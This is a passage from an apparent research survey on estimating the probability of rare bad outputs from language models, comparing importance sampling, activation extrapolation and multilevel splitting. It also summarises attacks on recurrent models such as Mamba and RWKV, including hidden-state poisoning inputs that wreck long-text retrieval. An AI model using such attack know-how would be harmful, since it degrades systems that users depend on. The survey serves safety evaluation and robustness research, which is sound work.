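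Random testing has the same problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that if none of the sampled inputs causes the behaviour, the estimated probability is zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Testing 60,000 samples without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the probability is below about 1 in 20,000. A model that fails once in ten million inputs would almost certainly pass this test, but it would fail about 100 times in a billion uses.

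The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which carried out that work, gives an extreme case in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. A model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, because even a slight change to the input changes the whole output, so there is no way to improve a guess step by step. But one can still estimate the probability of that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. Estimating how likely a behaviour is can therefore be easier than finding an example of it.

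ARC compared two ways to estimate such probabilities. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which the behaviour is more common than in the original distribution p, and corrects for this by weighting each hit by p(x)/q(x). Suppose a model misbehaves only when two particular tokens are both present, each with probability 0.0001, so that the true rate is 10⁻⁸. If q raises each token's probability to 0.1, 1% of samples are hits. Each hit has a weight of (0.0001/0.1)² = 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, the true rate. A sample of 60,000 inputs from q would contain about 600 hits, while a sample of the same size from p would almost certainly contain none.

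The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the behaviour. It therefore doesn't need to find an input that produces the behaviour. ARC's better version splits the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 1,000 real samples yield a million artificial ones.

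ARC tested importance sampling and extrapolation on small transformers with one, two or four layers. For each of eight input distributions, they picked 256 tokens that the model would output with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They had measured these probabilities using far more samples than the methods were allowed. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by extrapolation and then plain sampling. However, importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, so it would fail on the hash, but extrapolation might work there.

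The setting was very simple, because the tokens of each input were independent of one another, unlike those of real text, and the behaviour was a single output token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also objects that ARC's extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because the two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. It proposes a version of multilevel splitting instead, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of inputs reach a first score, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on for eight levels, the final event has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Splitting methods generate new inputs from those that reached the previous level, so they closely resemble an evolutionary search that keeps track of probabilities.

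All these estimates average over p(x), the distribution of inputs, so an input that always causes the behaviour hardly affects the result if almost nobody would type it. An attacker can choose that input however improbable it is. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that the behaviour will rarely happen by accident, but it is evidence about attacks only if something, such as a likelihood filter, keeps improbable inputs out.

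### Newer recurrent language models

Recurrent networks have returned to language modelling in new forms, such as Mamba and RWKV. Like an LSTM, they update a fixed-size state at each token, but they can be trained much faster on long texts. They retain only this state from earlier tokens, whereas a transformer can attend to every token in its context.

This seems to create a weakness that transformers don't share. In Mamba, the current token influences how much of the old state the model keeps. If the state normally keeps 99% of its content at each step, 37% of the original content remains after 100 tokens. If one of those tokens makes the state keep only 1%, less than 0.4% remains. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that inputs which overwrite the state this way severely damaged Mamba's ability to retrieve information from long texts, but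 did not harm transformers in the same way.

The position of an edit also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) tested several of these networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Altering the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy by 81%, while altering the first 32 cut it by only 2%. RWKV's accuracy fell from 47.4% on unaltered pictures to 15% or less under two of the attacks, but stayed at 46% or more under two others. The networks classified each picture from their state after the last pixel, so recent pixels had the most influence. The paper predicts similar effects in language models but tested only pictures.

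*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) studied a related network that predicts time series such as road traffic. Attackers who knew nothing about the network could easily raise its errors. The paper leaves targeted attacks, which aim for a particular false forecast, to future work.

The three studies measure only how much an attack damages performance, not whether an attacker can force a chosen output, which the searches on LSTM generators tried to do. None covers xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM and the new model most similar to the networks in the older experiments. It has a larger memory than the LSTM but still compresses the text into a fixed-size state, so it might have the same weakness as Mamba.
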